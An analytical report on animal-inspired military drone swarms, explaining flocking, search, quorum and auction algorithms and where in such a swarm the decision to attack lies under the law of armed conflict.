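# Animal-inspired swarms of military aircraft and vessels: judging whether they may decide to kill

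## What a military swarm is and what it means to delegate a lethal decision

A military swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft, boats, or ground or underwater vehicles that coordinate to act as one system. Several armed forces are developing swarms, and many designs take their rules from bird flocks, ant colonies, bee swarms and hunting packs. In these designs, each machine acts on its own sensors and on messages from its neighbours, without a central controller. Engineers call this decentralised control. The group can then behave in ways that no single machine's instructions contain, which is called emergent behaviour. Governments, lawyers and officers disagree about whether an armed swarm may choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

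### What counts as a swarm

People ordinarily use "swarm" for almost any large number of drones in the air at once. At least three different arrangements can look alike from the ground.

In a mass of separately piloted drones, the drones exchange nothing with each other, and each pilot chooses what to hit. For example, fifty pilots can make a heavy attack on a column of vehicles by each flying one drone at it.

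In a pre-programmed formation, planners write each path before take-off. Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, an external computer commanded every drone, so none made its own decisions. Weapons can be pre-programmed in the same way. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, each drone in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 had satellite navigation, some autonomy and a preset target, which together make a drone much more lethal even if it cannot communicate with the others.

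In the remaining arrangement, the group coordinates itself. Only this arrangement is a swarm as defined above. Its members share information, by radio or by watching their neighbours, and divide the work as they go. If one aircraft crashes, the others close the gap without anyone having to rewrite the plan.

Real systems often fall somewhere between these types. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence institute, describes most current technology as one operator using software to direct many machines, perhaps a hundred. A 2007 study had predicted a limit of five. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, lists control from a ground station or a single lead drone as well as distributed control. A group that follows a lead drone coordinates, so it can count as a swarm,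 but its control is centralised and an enemy who destroys the leader may disable the rest.

The number of machines is a poor test of whether a group is a swarm. GAO sets the minimum at three drones, while some experts whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite would accept two and others want at least forty. NATO had no agreed definition when the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military centre that advises the alliance, published *Defining the Swarm* (2022). The article proposes to define a swarm by what an observer can see, which is several machines moving in a coordinated way towards an objective, and to leave the inner workings to narrower terms. That definition suits someone who has to shoot the machines down, but it is of little use to someone deciding whether to permit them, who needs to know how they work inside. The centre also concedes that an observer cannot tell from movement alone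 how a group is controlled, so film of thirty drones arriving together is weak evidence about who or what chose the target.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A swarm may be unarmed, and autonomous weapons do not have to be part of a swarm. An autonomous weapon system, once a person activates it, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention in those tasks. An engagement is one use of force against one target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, uses much the same definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). So does the US Department of Defense, which expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. United Nations texts use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS.

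The definition is broad enough to include landmines and the missile interceptors that navies and armies have had for decades, as Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A landmine has no real computer, but it explodes when someone steps on it, without anyone choosing the victim. Narrower definitions have problems too. Britain's defence ministry once used "autonomous" only for systems able to understand higher-level intent, which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and wanted none. Lundgren and Wood prefer to keep a broad base definition and then specify, for each system, which functions are autonomous, what it attacks and whether it operates in a swarm. That seems right for judging a particular weapon, because the label "autonomous" alone doesn't distinguish a ship's defensive gun from a group of armed aircraft searching for targets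 over a town.

### Forty aircraft and twenty launchers

In an invented example, a commander sends 40 armed aircraft to an area 20 km by 20 km. Intelligence officers believe that it contains 20 mobile missile launchers. It also contains 2,000 other vehicles, mostly civilian lorries, buses and farm machinery, with some army transport. Roughly one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher. The enemy is jamming the radio link between the aircraft and their base by drowning the signal in noise, so no one at the base can receive their sensor data or send them orders. The aircraft can still exchange messages with one another over short distances.

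The designers could have programmed the aircraft to return home when the link fails, a kind of automatic response that RUSI describes as technically undemanding. The aircraft could also have been programmed to keep searching and report what they found later. Either choice leaves the launchers free to fire, so the question is whether the forty aircraft may attack on their own.

The case differs from how armed forces use autonomous weapons today. According to the ICRC, these weapons typically attack missiles, radars or warships, mostly in places without civilians. Many are fixed in position, and almost all have an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. The ICRC makes an exception for mines, which are a bad precedent. The forty aircraft also attack a weapon, but they roam, have no supervisor and are surrounded by civilians.

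### The steps of an attack

Officers break an attack into steps, but their lists vary. Lundgren and Wood recommend a common one for thinking about autonomy: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A slightly plainer list is enough for the forty aircraft: search, detect, identify, select, engage, assess.

The aircraft begin by searching. If they share the box evenly, each covers ten square kilometres. One of them then detects something, which means only that a sensor has picked an object out of its background, perhaps a warm engine under trees. To identify the object, software compares the sensor readings with a target profile, the set of features that the system treats as marking a valid target. Here the profile might include the vehicle's length, the number of its axles and the shape of its load. If the readings fit, the aircraft reports a match. This report is a nomination, made before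 any attack. It may be a false positive, in which the system wrongly reports another object, such as a pipe lorry with the right outline, as a valid target.

Selection is the choice to attack a particular nominated vehicle now, with whatever people and buildings are near it at that moment. Engagement is the strike. In assessment, a sensor then examines the result, and the group either moves on or sends another aircraft to attack the same vehicle.

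People can hand over some of these steps and keep the rest. They might let the aircraft search and detect, but have an analyst look at every image before anything else happens. They might also identify a launcher themselves and let the aircraft follow it along a road, which Lundgren and Wood consider much less troubling than a machine that finds the target for itself. Similarly, under the ICRC's definition, a weapon is not autonomous just because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen.

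Selection is more complicated with a swarm, because both the target and the aircraft that will attack it must be chosen. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe an arrangement in which a human operator picks the target and authorises the swarm as a whole, and the swarm then chooses which members should strike, based on distance and payload. The machines make only the second choice, so by the ICRC's test this would not be an autonomous weapon. If a manufacturer says that its drones "allocate targets among themselves", a reviewer should ask whether they only divide up targets a human has picked or also pick the targets, which would be far more serious.

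Writers also disagree about the word "decision". Lundgren and Wood hold that machines only execute processes and never decide anything in a sense that matters to law or ethics. The ICRC insists that the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack always belongs to a human. Both points are fair, but neither removes the problem. Delegating a lethal decision means arranging for a machine's output to determine, with no further human judgement, which object the weapon hits. The people who make this arrangement remain answerable for it.

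### In, on and outside the loop

The usual shorthand for these arrangements describes a person's position relative to the "loop" from sensing to striking. A person in the loop must approve each attack before it happens. A person on the loop watches the system and can stop it, but the system attacks without waiting for approval. A person outside the loop activates the system and then has no part in individual attacks.

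If the forty aircraft need a supervisor's approval for each strike, jamming the link stops their attacks. If they can attack unless the supervisor vetoes a strike, jamming blocks the veto and the attacks continue. The supervisor is then out of the loop, although nobody changed a setting or decided to remove him. So describing a system as having "a human on the loop" is incomplete without explaining what it does when the link fails.

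Even with a working link, supervising a swarm differs from supervising a single weapon. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue that directly controlling each machine in a large group is impossible and would defeat the purpose, and that humans have to control the group as a whole instead. In practice, the person sets a mission and some limits, and perhaps can signal the swarm to abort.

### Setting the target type without knowing the target

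Suppose a careful commander's orders name one type of launcher, one area and a two-hour period. The commander might then seem to have chosen the targets, while the aircraft only carry out that choice.

The commander has chosen a description of a target. At the moment of activation, 2,020 vehicles are in the box, many of them moving, and others may drive in. Which of them will fit the profile depends on the camera angle, a tarpaulin or the afternoon heat. A gunner who fires at a map reference may be wrong about what is there, but he knows where he is firing and when the shell will land, and he can ask someone to look first. The commander of the forty aircraft cannot ask someone to check a vehicle that nothing has yet detected. The ICRC's central concern is that users of autonomous weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, exactly where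 and when it will happen, or who else it will affect.

Coordination between the aircraft makes prediction even harder. Each aircraft's path depends on where its neighbours have flown, so which vehicle it meets, and from what angle, depends on a long series of small interactions. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method that explains how individual rules produce a group's behaviour. They note that this does not make a swarm uncontrollable. A commander may be able to predict with some confidence how many launchers the group will probably find, without knowing which lorry it will mistake for one.

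### The law in brief, and who has to apply it

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Three of its rules matter most here. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check their targets, minimize civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

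None of these is a matter of recognising shapes. A launcher is a weapon, so its status is more stable than that of a requisitioned van, but a correct match does not establish what stands beside it or what destroying it would achieve at that moment. Since the commander cannot judge each strike as it comes, the ICRC holds that he must judge all possible strikes beforehand, over the whole area and period of operation. It also says that activating such a weapon against a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The case of the forty aircraft is close to this. However, the ICRC wants a new treaty, and it acknowledges that states differ over what existing law requires.

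Several people have to answer the question, but in different forms. Before the aircraft enter service, a weapons reviewer asks whether their normal or expected use would be lawful, a check that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of states party to it. The commander asks about using them in a particular area at a particular time. Legislators decide what their own forces may buy and use. Negotiators try to agree on limits between states, chiefly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members extended their expert group's work by two years in November 2026, as A News, a Turkish broadcaster, reported.

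This report first explains how rules taken from animal groups control aircraft and boats, and at what point a group with no leader comes to attack something. It then establishes which of the advertised systems work and what armed forces have done with them in combat. This evidence makes it possible to estimate how often the forty aircraft would hit the wrong vehicle, and to test whether anyone really controls them. The legal review depends on both answers. The rest of the report covers who answers for a wrong strike, how the military and ethical arguments weigh against each other, and what states have been able to agree on.

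## How animal groups became rules for controlling machines

Much of today's flocking software comes from computer animation. In the 1980s, an animator who wanted a flock of birds on screen had to plot a path for every bird and make sure that none collided. *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (Reynolds, 1987) replaced these paths with a short set of steering rules, the same for each simulated bird, or "boid". A flock formed once the boids could react to each other. Researchers have since built hundreds of models on those rules, and some are now used to control drones.

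### Reynolds's three rules

Each boid steers away from neighbours that are too close, matches its neighbours' speed and heading, and moves towards their average position. Engineers usually call these rules separation, alignment and cohesion. One common way to write them is as a change to an aircraft's velocity:

v_i(t + Δt) = v_i(t) + Δt (w_s S_i + w_a A_i + w_c C_i)

Here v_i(t) is the velocity (speed and direction) of aircraft i at time t, and Δt is the time until the next calculation. S_i is an arrow pointing away from neighbours that are too close. A_i is the neighbours' average velocity minus the aircraft's own, and C_i is their average position minus its own. The designer chooses the weights w_s, w_a and w_c, which set how strongly the aircraft follows each rule.

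Suppose an aircraft flies north at 20 metres per second while its neighbours fly east at the same speed. If only the alignment rule is on, with a weight of 0.1 and one calculation per second, the aircraft loses 2 metres per second of northward speed and gains 2 eastward, which turns it about six degrees. A second later it turns a little more, and its neighbours have begun to turn towards its heading.

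Reynolds found that simply adding the three terms together fails in emergencies. If one rule calls for a hard left turn and another for a hard right, the two nearly cancel and the boid flies straight into a wall. He therefore ranked the rules. A boid's limited acceleration goes first to avoiding collisions, then to matching velocity, and only then to staying with the group.

He also found that the flock moved convincingly, and could split to pass an obstacle, when each boid responded only to those nearby. In an earlier version, each boid steered towards the centre of the whole flock, and a scattered flock would collapse inwards all at once.

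The rules keep a flock together but don't determine where it goes, so Reynolds added a "migratory urge", a direction or target point that the animator's script passed to every boid. The members of a group can control their own movement while someone outside it sets the destination. The animator's control was still loose, and Reynolds admitted spending a lot of time trying to make flocks move as he intended.

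### Measuring how well a group is aligned

Researchers measure alignment with a single number, which physicists call an order parameter:

φ = |(1/N) Σ v_i/|v_i||

N is the number of aircraft. Dividing each velocity v_i by its length |v_i| leaves an arrow of length one that shows only direction. The formula averages these arrows over the group (Σ means "add up") and takes the length of the result. φ is 1 if all the aircraft fly the same way and 0 if their directions cancel out.

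If two aircraft head north and two head east, their arrows, written as (east, north), are (0, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 0). The average is (0.5, 0.5), and φ is its length, √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71. If the eastbound pair turned south, φ would fall to 0, even though the aircraft in each pair would still be flying in the same direction as each other.

### Why starlings follow a fixed number of neighbours

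Reynolds's boids react to whatever lies within a set radius, and most later models used the same rule. Hardly anyone had checked it against real birds, because measuring the position of each bird in a large flock is difficult. For *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance* (2007), Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues photographed starlings above Rome's main railway station with paired cameras in the winter of 2005–06. They reconstructed ten flights in three dimensions, with up to 2,600 birds in a flock.

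Researchers inferred which neighbours a starling responds to from the positions of those neighbours. A bird's nearest neighbour is seldom directly in front of or behind it. This pattern weakens with each successive neighbour and disappears after the sixth or seventh. Birds further away are spread evenly in all directions, as if the first bird had no influence on them.

The average gap between nearest neighbours ranged from 0.68 metres in the tightest flock to 1.51 metres in the loosest. A radius that takes in ten neighbours in the tightest flock takes in only one in the loosest. Yet the number of neighbours that influenced each bird stayed at about six or seven. Starlings therefore seem to track a fixed number of neighbours, however far away they are.

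To see why this might help, Ballerini and colleagues simulated a predator attacking two kinds of flock. When birds responded to everything within a fixed radius, the flock most often broke into five pieces, many of them single birds, because a bird pushed beyond the radius lost contact and did not turn back. The flock most often stayed whole when each bird followed a fixed number of neighbours, since a bird that drifted away still followed its six or seven neighbours and turned back towards them. *Flocking* (2021), a later paper on both kinds of model, cites simulations in which the fixed-number model was also more stable.

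The starling study covers one species above one roost, and its simulated attack took place in two dimensions, so the claim that flocks need this rule goes further than the evidence. The finding still matters to engineers, but the rule is harder to copy than it looks. Starlings find their neighbours by sight, whereas most drones rely on radio, which has a maximum range however many neighbours the software is set to follow. The forty aircraft in the missile-launcher example would be about three kilometres apart if spread evenly over their 400 square kilometres. If jamming cut their radio range to two kilometres, an aircraft programmed to follow its nearest six neighbours would be unable to detect any of them.

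### Ant trails for searching

Flocking keeps aircraft together, but a search usually requires them to spread out, so designers have borrowed from ants for this task. An ant that finds food lays a scent trail on the way home. Other ants tend to follow the trail and add to it, while the scent evaporates. A trail therefore grows stronger while its food source is good and fades once the source is exhausted, without any ant comparing sources.

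For aircraft, designers replace the scent with numbers on a digital map that the group shares. If τ is the strength of the mark in one square of the map, each step changes it to

τ_new = (1 − ρ)τ + δ

where ρ is the fraction that evaporates and δ is what passing aircraft add. With ρ at 0.1 per minute, a mark that nobody renews falls to about 35 per cent of its strength in ten minutes.

In a search, the designer can reverse the ants' preference and make the aircraft avoid strong marks. They then head for ground that none of them has visited lately. Because the marks fade, the aircraft eventually return to places they have searched, which is useful when the launchers can move. The method depends on the aircraft sharing roughly the same map. If jamming breaks them into groups that cannot exchange updates, the groups will search some of the same ground twice.

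Designers can also keep the ants' original preference for strongly marked places and use it to call for help. An aircraft that detects a possible launcher marks the place strongly, and others come to look. The mark attracts them just as well if the first aircraft has mistaken a pipe lorry for a launcher. A false trail sends ants on some wasted journeys and then evaporates. With armed aircraft, the consequences depend on what the newcomers do when they arrive, which the trail rule doesn't specify.

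### Honeybee quorums for choosing

A honeybee swarm looking for a new home has to settle on one site. Scouts inspect possible sites and return to perform a waggle dance, which tells other bees where a site is and lasts longer for a better one. Bees that follow the dance inspect the site themselves and may then dance for it too. Once the number of scouts at one site reaches a threshold, called the quorum, they start preparing the swarm to leave. No bee needs to visit every site or count votes across the swarm.

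Pillot, Gautrais and colleagues (2011) note in *Scalable Rules for Coherent Group Motion in a Gregarious Vertebrate* that animal groups deciding when to move off often show a quorum-like response, in which individuals become much more likely to go once enough others have gone.

A designer can write a quorum into software as a single number, for example by requiring three aircraft to report the same object before the group treats the report as reliable. A higher number makes the group slower and usually more accurate. The gain in accuracy comes from independent inspection, as when a scout bee follows another's dance but still examines the nest cavity for itself. Three aircraft with identical software, looking at the same lorry from similar angles, may well all make the same mistake. If the second and third only repeat the first one's report, the quorum does not improve accuracy.

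### How a few informed members steer a group

In a moving group, often only a few animals know the way. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, asked whether those few could lead if the others had no means of recognising them. In their computer model, every animal avoids collisions and otherwise stays close to its neighbours and aligned with them. This gives each one a desired direction, d_i. A minority also know a preferred direction, g_i, perhaps towards food, and they mix the two:

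d_i′ = (d_i + ω g_i) / |d_i + ω g_i|

The arrows d_i and g_i each have length one, and dividing their weighted sum by its length gives a result of length one too. The weight ω sets how much the animal's own information counts relative to its neighbours' movement. If the neighbours draw the animal north but it knows that the food is to the east, it heads about 27 degrees east of north when ω is 0.5, and north-east when ω is 1.

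The uninformed animals follow because they align with whoever is near them. A larger group needs a smaller share of informed animals to reach the same accuracy. Couzin and colleagues cite evidence that about 5 per cent of a honeybee swarm can guide the rest to a new nest. *How collective reward structure impedes group decision making* describes an experiment with people in which the few who knew where the better reward lay drew the others there by moving first and staying close together.

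In simulated groups of 50 with five informed members, a larger ω made the group's direction more accurate but also made the group more likely to break up, because the informed members pulled away from animals that could not keep up with the change. When informed members preferred different directions, the group took the average if the directions were close and chose one if they were far apart. It usually chose the majority's direction, even when the majority was six against five. The animals did not know which side was larger or that the group was divided.

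An operator who can still reach a few of the forty aircraft through the jamming might turn the whole group by giving those few a new heading. But in the model, the uninformed members follow a mistaken leader as readily as a correct one, so an enemy might also turn the group by feeding false positions to a few aircraft. A few faulty sensors could have the same effect by accident.

### Pursuit rules from predators

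Predators often hunt prey that is faster than they are, as wolves do with elk and coyotes with pronghorn. A chaser flying at 15 metres per second directly behind a quarry doing 20 falls another five metres behind every second. *Autonomous Mission Control of Drone Flocks* (Vicsek, 2019), a final report to the US Air Force on research that it funded, describes work on how slower hunters succeed by cooperating and using barriers such as river banks. A barrier forces the prey to turn, which brings it closer to hunters that did not follow directly behind.

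Rules for group pursuit can be very short. In one version, each pursuer approaches the quarry until it reaches a set distance, then keeps that distance while moving away from any other pursuer nearby. The pursuers spread out into a ring around the quarry, although they have no instruction to form one. Vicsek suggests using group pursuit to catch intruders in an airspace.

These rules apply once a target has been chosen. Some engineers have also modelled the choice of target on predators. A team at Beihang University in China based its model on hawks, and the next section describes its experiment.

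### Thirty drones without a leader

Rules that work in simulation often fail outdoors. Messages arrive late, satellite positioning is off by a few metres, and an aircraft cannot change direction instantly. A drone reacting to where its neighbour was a second ago may turn too far, correct too late and make the whole flock swing back and forth. Outdoor flocks in which the aircraft avoided one another had reached about ten drones before Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues flew thirty, as reported in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (2018).

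Each of their quadcopters, small helicopters with four rotors, calculated its own movements on board, with no leader and no commands from a base station. The researchers kept the repulsion and alignment rules but replaced attraction with virtual walls around an area 200 to 260 metres across. They also changed the alignment rule to allow for braking. Drones close together had to fly at almost the same velocity, but those farther apart could differ more because they had room to slow down.

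The model had 11 adjustable settings, too many to tune by hand, so the team used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many combinations, keeps the best and varies them. For each speed, the algorithm tested 15,000 combinations in simulated ten-minute flights. One surprising result was that a gentle repulsion that began at a long distance worked better than a strong one close up.

The best settings in simulation still allowed a few collisions, so Vásárhelyi and colleagues strengthened two of the rules for the real drones. Stronger repulsion spread the drones out, and stronger alignment damped the swinging but made the flock slower to respond. In flights at 4, 6 and 8 metres per second, the drones avoided each other and the virtual walls and obstacles. On average the nearest neighbour was 12 to 30 metres away, and the closest approaches were between about 5 and 15 metres.

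The drones managed this while typically receiving only 40 to 80 per cent of the messages from nearby drones. Reception was almost perfect within 20 metres, but long gaps appeared beyond 50, so the most reliable data came from the neighbours most likely to cause a collision. When messages failed to arrive, each drone used its neighbours' last known velocity to estimate their positions.

That is good evidence that a group can fly safely without a central controller when its radio link is poor. It is weaker evidence that a group can do so under deliberate jamming, because the drones got their own positions from satellites and their neighbours' by radio, and an enemy can attack both. Higher speeds also require better communication. In simulations at 32 metres per second, the flock avoided collisions only when messages arrived in less than a second and reached more than 240 metres.

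Vicsek, who was one of the team, had promised the Air Force a more ambitious flock, with several levels of leaders and followers but still no central computer. He reported that this proved unfeasible, partly because of slow procurement, but that the flock had managed nearly all the planned tasks without a hierarchy. Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023) have since reported a larger flight, of 100 drones, in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, though each drone had its own destination and the task was to avoid the others. Forty aircraft searching for launchers would need both to work as a flock and to avoid one another, since they would share one mission but constantly cross each other's paths.

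### Ten drones and an intruder

The Hungarian team kept to one cautious setting, but Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, varied the setting to see how the group's behaviour changed. They took their rules from studies of fish. Each of the ten drones responded only to the two neighbours that influenced it most. The main control was the alignment gain, which sets how strongly a drone turns to match those neighbours' heading. The drones flew near Bordeaux in April 2025, in a virtual arena 50 metres across, with gusts of up to 33 kilometres per hour.

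At low gain the drones stayed in a loose cluster, each pointing its own way. At high gain they flew together in one direction, with φ close to 1. Ten drones with random headings would have a φ of about 0.28. The change was abrupt, as when water freezes, and physicists call it a phase transition. Near the transition, φ fluctuated most and the drones responded most strongly to small disturbances.

An eleventh drone then flew towards the centre of the group. Near the transition, a frontal approach made the group turn away together. Their alignment, φ, dropped sharply but recovered within five or six seconds. At high gain, the group avoided the intruder while staying aligned throughout. At low gain, the drones mostly made room for it and hardly changed their overall velocity. In simulations, groups near the transition also recovered faster than strongly aligned ones. Verdoucq and colleagues conclude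 that operating near the transition makes a group more responsive but acknowledge that it also makes the group more vulnerable to measurement errors and changes in its surroundings. A group that turns promptly for a real threat will also turn for a gust or a bad position reading, and an enemy could make it turn by sending a cheap drone towards it.

Changing the gain in flight could let a group travel in a stable state and switch to a responsive one when needed. The drones took about 5 seconds to line up when the gain rose, but about 15 to loosen when it fell. An aircraft flying at 20 metres per second covers 300 metres in those 15 seconds.

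The transition occurred at gains between 0.05 and 0.075 in simulation, but between 0.1 and 0.2 outdoors, so a setting that kept a group steady and aligned in simulation could leave it unstable in the air. Simulated groups of twenty also needed about twice the gain of groups of ten to become equally aligned. A swarm that loses half its aircraft may therefore behave differently, even if nobody changes its settings.

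The experiment was small. The team flew each scenario at least twice, and one of the outdoor measurements did not fit the trend. The rules used only local information, but the hardware was not decentralised, because the drones received their commands through a ground control centre, twice per second. The flights therefore show how the rules behave in wind and with delayed signals, but they do not show that the group could continue after losing contact with the ground.

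### Where the animal analogy stops

These models show that local rules can hold a group together, spread it over an area, bring it to a decision and help it catch a moving object. None of them contains a rule for telling a lawful target from a protected one. Their variables are positions, velocities, preferred directions, trail strengths and the number of neighbours doing something. The equations don't include whether a vehicle is a launcher or a bus, so φ would be 1 if all forty aircraft flew towards either.

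Tuning improves a swarm only on the measures its designers choose to score, so it does not fill the gap. The evolutionary algorithm used to tune the Hungarian flock scored six measures, including collisions, speed and the number of drones that had lost contact with the rest. When a swarm has succeeded in thousands of simulated flights, a reviewer should ask what its designers scored.

Predators choose targets, often well, but their standard of success has little to do with the law. A pack does well to single out an injured animal that cannot keep up, whereas the law of armed conflict forbids attacks on a soldier whose wounds have put him out of the fight. Natural selection has tied a bee's judgement of a nest site to the survival of the colony, but nothing comparable ties a drone's target profile to the legal status of the vehicle in front of it.

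Engineers can add what the animals lack by giving each aircraft recognition software and using its output to set the strength of a trail or count towards a quorum. Verdoucq and colleagues say that simple rules limit a swarm's ability to pursue complex goals, and they propose adding a higher layer of decision-making. That may work, but the ability to tell a launcher from a lorry then comes entirely from the added software, and evidence that the aircraft flock well does not show how reliable that software is.

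## Finding where a decentralised group decides to attack

Suppose one of the forty aircraft reports a launcher under some trees, and ten minutes later a different aircraft destroys it. A rule in the software made the reported launcher a target, although the attack may seem to have happened without a decision because no leader gave an order and no single aircraft handled the whole sequence. A reviewer can find that rule by working backwards from the release of the weapon, asking which conditions had to hold first and which of them singled out the launcher.

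### From one detection to a strike

Researchers in civilian robotics have published methods for most of the steps before a strike, because robots that look for survivors or share out deliveries use the same steps. The sequence starts when the camera on one aircraft, number 7, picks up a warm object. The software opens a track, an estimate of the object's position and speed that it updates with each new image. It also compares the readings with the target profile and gives the object a match score, say 0.7 out of 1.

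Aircraft 7 then broadcasts the track to its neighbours. Aircraft 12, approaching from the other side, has a track 40 metres from that one. If each position may be wrong by 50 metres, the two tracks could belong to one vehicle or to two. Merging them wrongly could attach the launcher's axle count to the position of a bus parked next to it. Tracks can also swap when two vehicles pass on a road, leaving the bus labelled as the launcher.

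The aircraft also combine their match scores. Designers can tag every report with its origin, so that aircraft 7 does not count its own observation twice when aircraft 12 repeats it.

Suppose the combined score reaches 0.9, the threshold the designers set for attack, and the vehicle goes on the list of targets. Up to this point the aircraft have only described the vehicle. They then calculate which of them will attack, when and from what direction, but unless the design includes another check, no later step tests whether the vehicle is a launcher. The lethal decision in this design is made when the score reaches the threshold. An engineer chose that number, perhaps a year earlier, and the sensor readings on the day determine which vehicles reach it.

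The attacking aircraft may compare the vehicle with the profile again at close range. If a poor match cancels the attack, the reviewer has a second threshold to examine. A comparison that only helps the weapon steer gives no protection against a mistake.

Each aircraft also keeps its own copy of the target list, and there is no master copy. The copies diverge when messages fail to arrive, so the same vehicle can be listed as a target on aircraft 12 and as an unidentified object on aircraft 30.

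### Four ways to command a swarm

The threshold is not always on board the aircraft. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) sets out four models of command, from most to least centralised. Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, was concerned with how to command swarms well, but his models also help to locate the decision to attack.

Under centralised control, the machines send what they find to a central planner, which gives each of them a task. The planner, which may be a person or a program, makes the decision. This arrangement is the easiest to inspect, but it needs a lot of bandwidth (capacity to carry data), and the machines must be able to reach the planner. If the planner for the forty aircraft is at the base, jamming stops the attacks, but if it is a computer on one of the aircraft, the attacks can continue without the base.

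In a hierarchy, "squad" controllers each direct a few machines and take orders from a higher level. Which level chooses the target depends on how specific those orders are. An order to destroy the vehicle at a certain crossroads already specifies the target, but an order to clear a valley of launchers leaves the squad controller to choose what to attack. A diagram of the hierarchy looks the same in both cases, so a reviewer needs to see the orders that the system can send.

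Machines that coordinate by consensus exchange messages and settle on a plan by voting or by auction. Scharre suggests this for groups with little bandwidth between them. The decision comes from the rule for counting votes or comparing bids, and from whatever determines which objects the group votes or bids on, rather than from any single machine.

Scharre's last model is emergent coordination, in which machines react to one another. They may not exchange messages at all, in which case jamming has nothing to block. They can instead watch their neighbours, as birds do, or respond to changes that others have made to their surroundings, as termites do when they build. Each machine then carries its own complete rule for attacking, so each of the forty aircraft decides separately. Their decisions may still affect one another. If the rule makes an aircraft more likely to attack when its neighbour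 dives, one false positive can lead to several strikes.

Scharre accepts that an entirely decentralised swarm may be harder to control, because its specific actions are not necessarily predictable. In its favour, he cites the Allied paratroopers in Normandy in 1944. Their airdrop scattered them and wrecked detailed plans, but the Germans found the small groups almost impossible to counter. He thinks guidance as simple as "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you" can work. It worked for the paratroopers partly because they understood much that the order left out. A soldier would normally see that a farmer was not a target, despite his different clothes, but a machine with only that rule would shoot the farmer.

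The models can also be mixed. Scharre expects the best swarms to use bandwidth when they have it and to decentralise when they do not. Another article on the defence website War on the Rocks, which also published Scharre's, describes a self-organising group that keeps a common picture over short-range links while its communications with headquarters are jammed. This flexibility is a military strength, but the decision to attack can shift during a flight from an analyst at the base to an onboard threshold. A reviewer should therefore ask where the decision is made in each mode and what triggers the change. Mixing can also preserve control, since aircraft can fly by emergent rules and still need central permission to fire.

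### An auction with three aircraft and two targets

Auctions are a common way of reaching consensus and are simple enough to work through by hand. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes two auctions for fleets of autonomous vehicles. In the more general one, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, each machine can take several tasks in order. In its simplest form, each machine takes at most one.

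Three aircraft, A, B and C, have two targets on their list. Each aircraft scores each target, and a higher score means the aircraft is better placed to attack that target.

| Aircraft | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 5 |

Each aircraft first bids its score on the target it scores highest. A bids 9 on target 1, B bids 8 on target 1, and C bids 5 on target 2. Each aircraft then sends its neighbours the highest bid it has recorded for each target. When A's higher bid reaches B, B gives up target 1. B's score for target 2 is only 3, which cannot beat C's 5, so B gets no target. A attacks target 1 and C attacks target 2, for a total score of 14.

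A better plan would have assigned A to target 2 and B to target 1, for a total of 7 + 8 = 15. The auction did not produce this plan because nothing led A to give up its best target, and no bid showed that B was well suited only to target 1.

Choi and colleagues proved a limit on how bad the result can be, given certain assumptions about the scores. In the one-task case, the auction gives the same result as repeatedly picking the highest score left in the table and crossing out its row and column. Each pick rules out at most two pairings from the best possible plan, one that uses the same aircraft and one that uses the same target. Neither can score higher than the pick, so the total is at least half the best possible.

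Now suppose that jamming cuts B off from A and C. B never learns of A's bid of 9, so A and B both keep target 1 and attack it. This happens only if no route connects A and B, because otherwise C could pass A's bid to B. The second strike may waste a weapon, and if it comes two minutes after the first, it may also hit people who have run to help the wounded. A commander who judged the likely civilian harm from one warhead would then have underestimated it.

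A reviewer can question the scoring formula, the bidding rule and what an aircraft does when it is cut off. People chose all three, although nobody chose the 14-point plan or the double attack.

Choi and colleagues also showed that the aircraft reach a conflict-free plan, in which no two aircraft have the same task, even when they have different pictures of the situation or the network between them changes. Such a plan can include a wrong task. If target 2 is a pipe lorry, the auction will still assign it to C.

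If a person approved every target on the list and there are enough weapons for all, the auction only determines which aircraft attacks which target. But if the list has three vehicles and only two aircraft are armed, the auction also determines which vehicle is not attacked.

The scoring formula then strongly affects which target the group attacks first. Suppose the score is ten times the match score, minus a penalty for distance. A launcher with a match of 0.95 and a distance penalty of 3 scores 6.5. A lorry that the software has mistaken for a launcher, with a match of 0.90 and a distance penalty of 1, scores 8, so the group attacks the lorry first. The formula does not account for people nearby. Designers could add a term for them, but the aircraft would need some way to estimate it.

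Allowing several targets per aircraft makes the plan less stable. Under the bundle algorithm, an aircraft that loses one target to a higher bid also drops every target it added later, because it calculated their scores for a route that visited the lost target first. One late message can therefore change several planned attacks.

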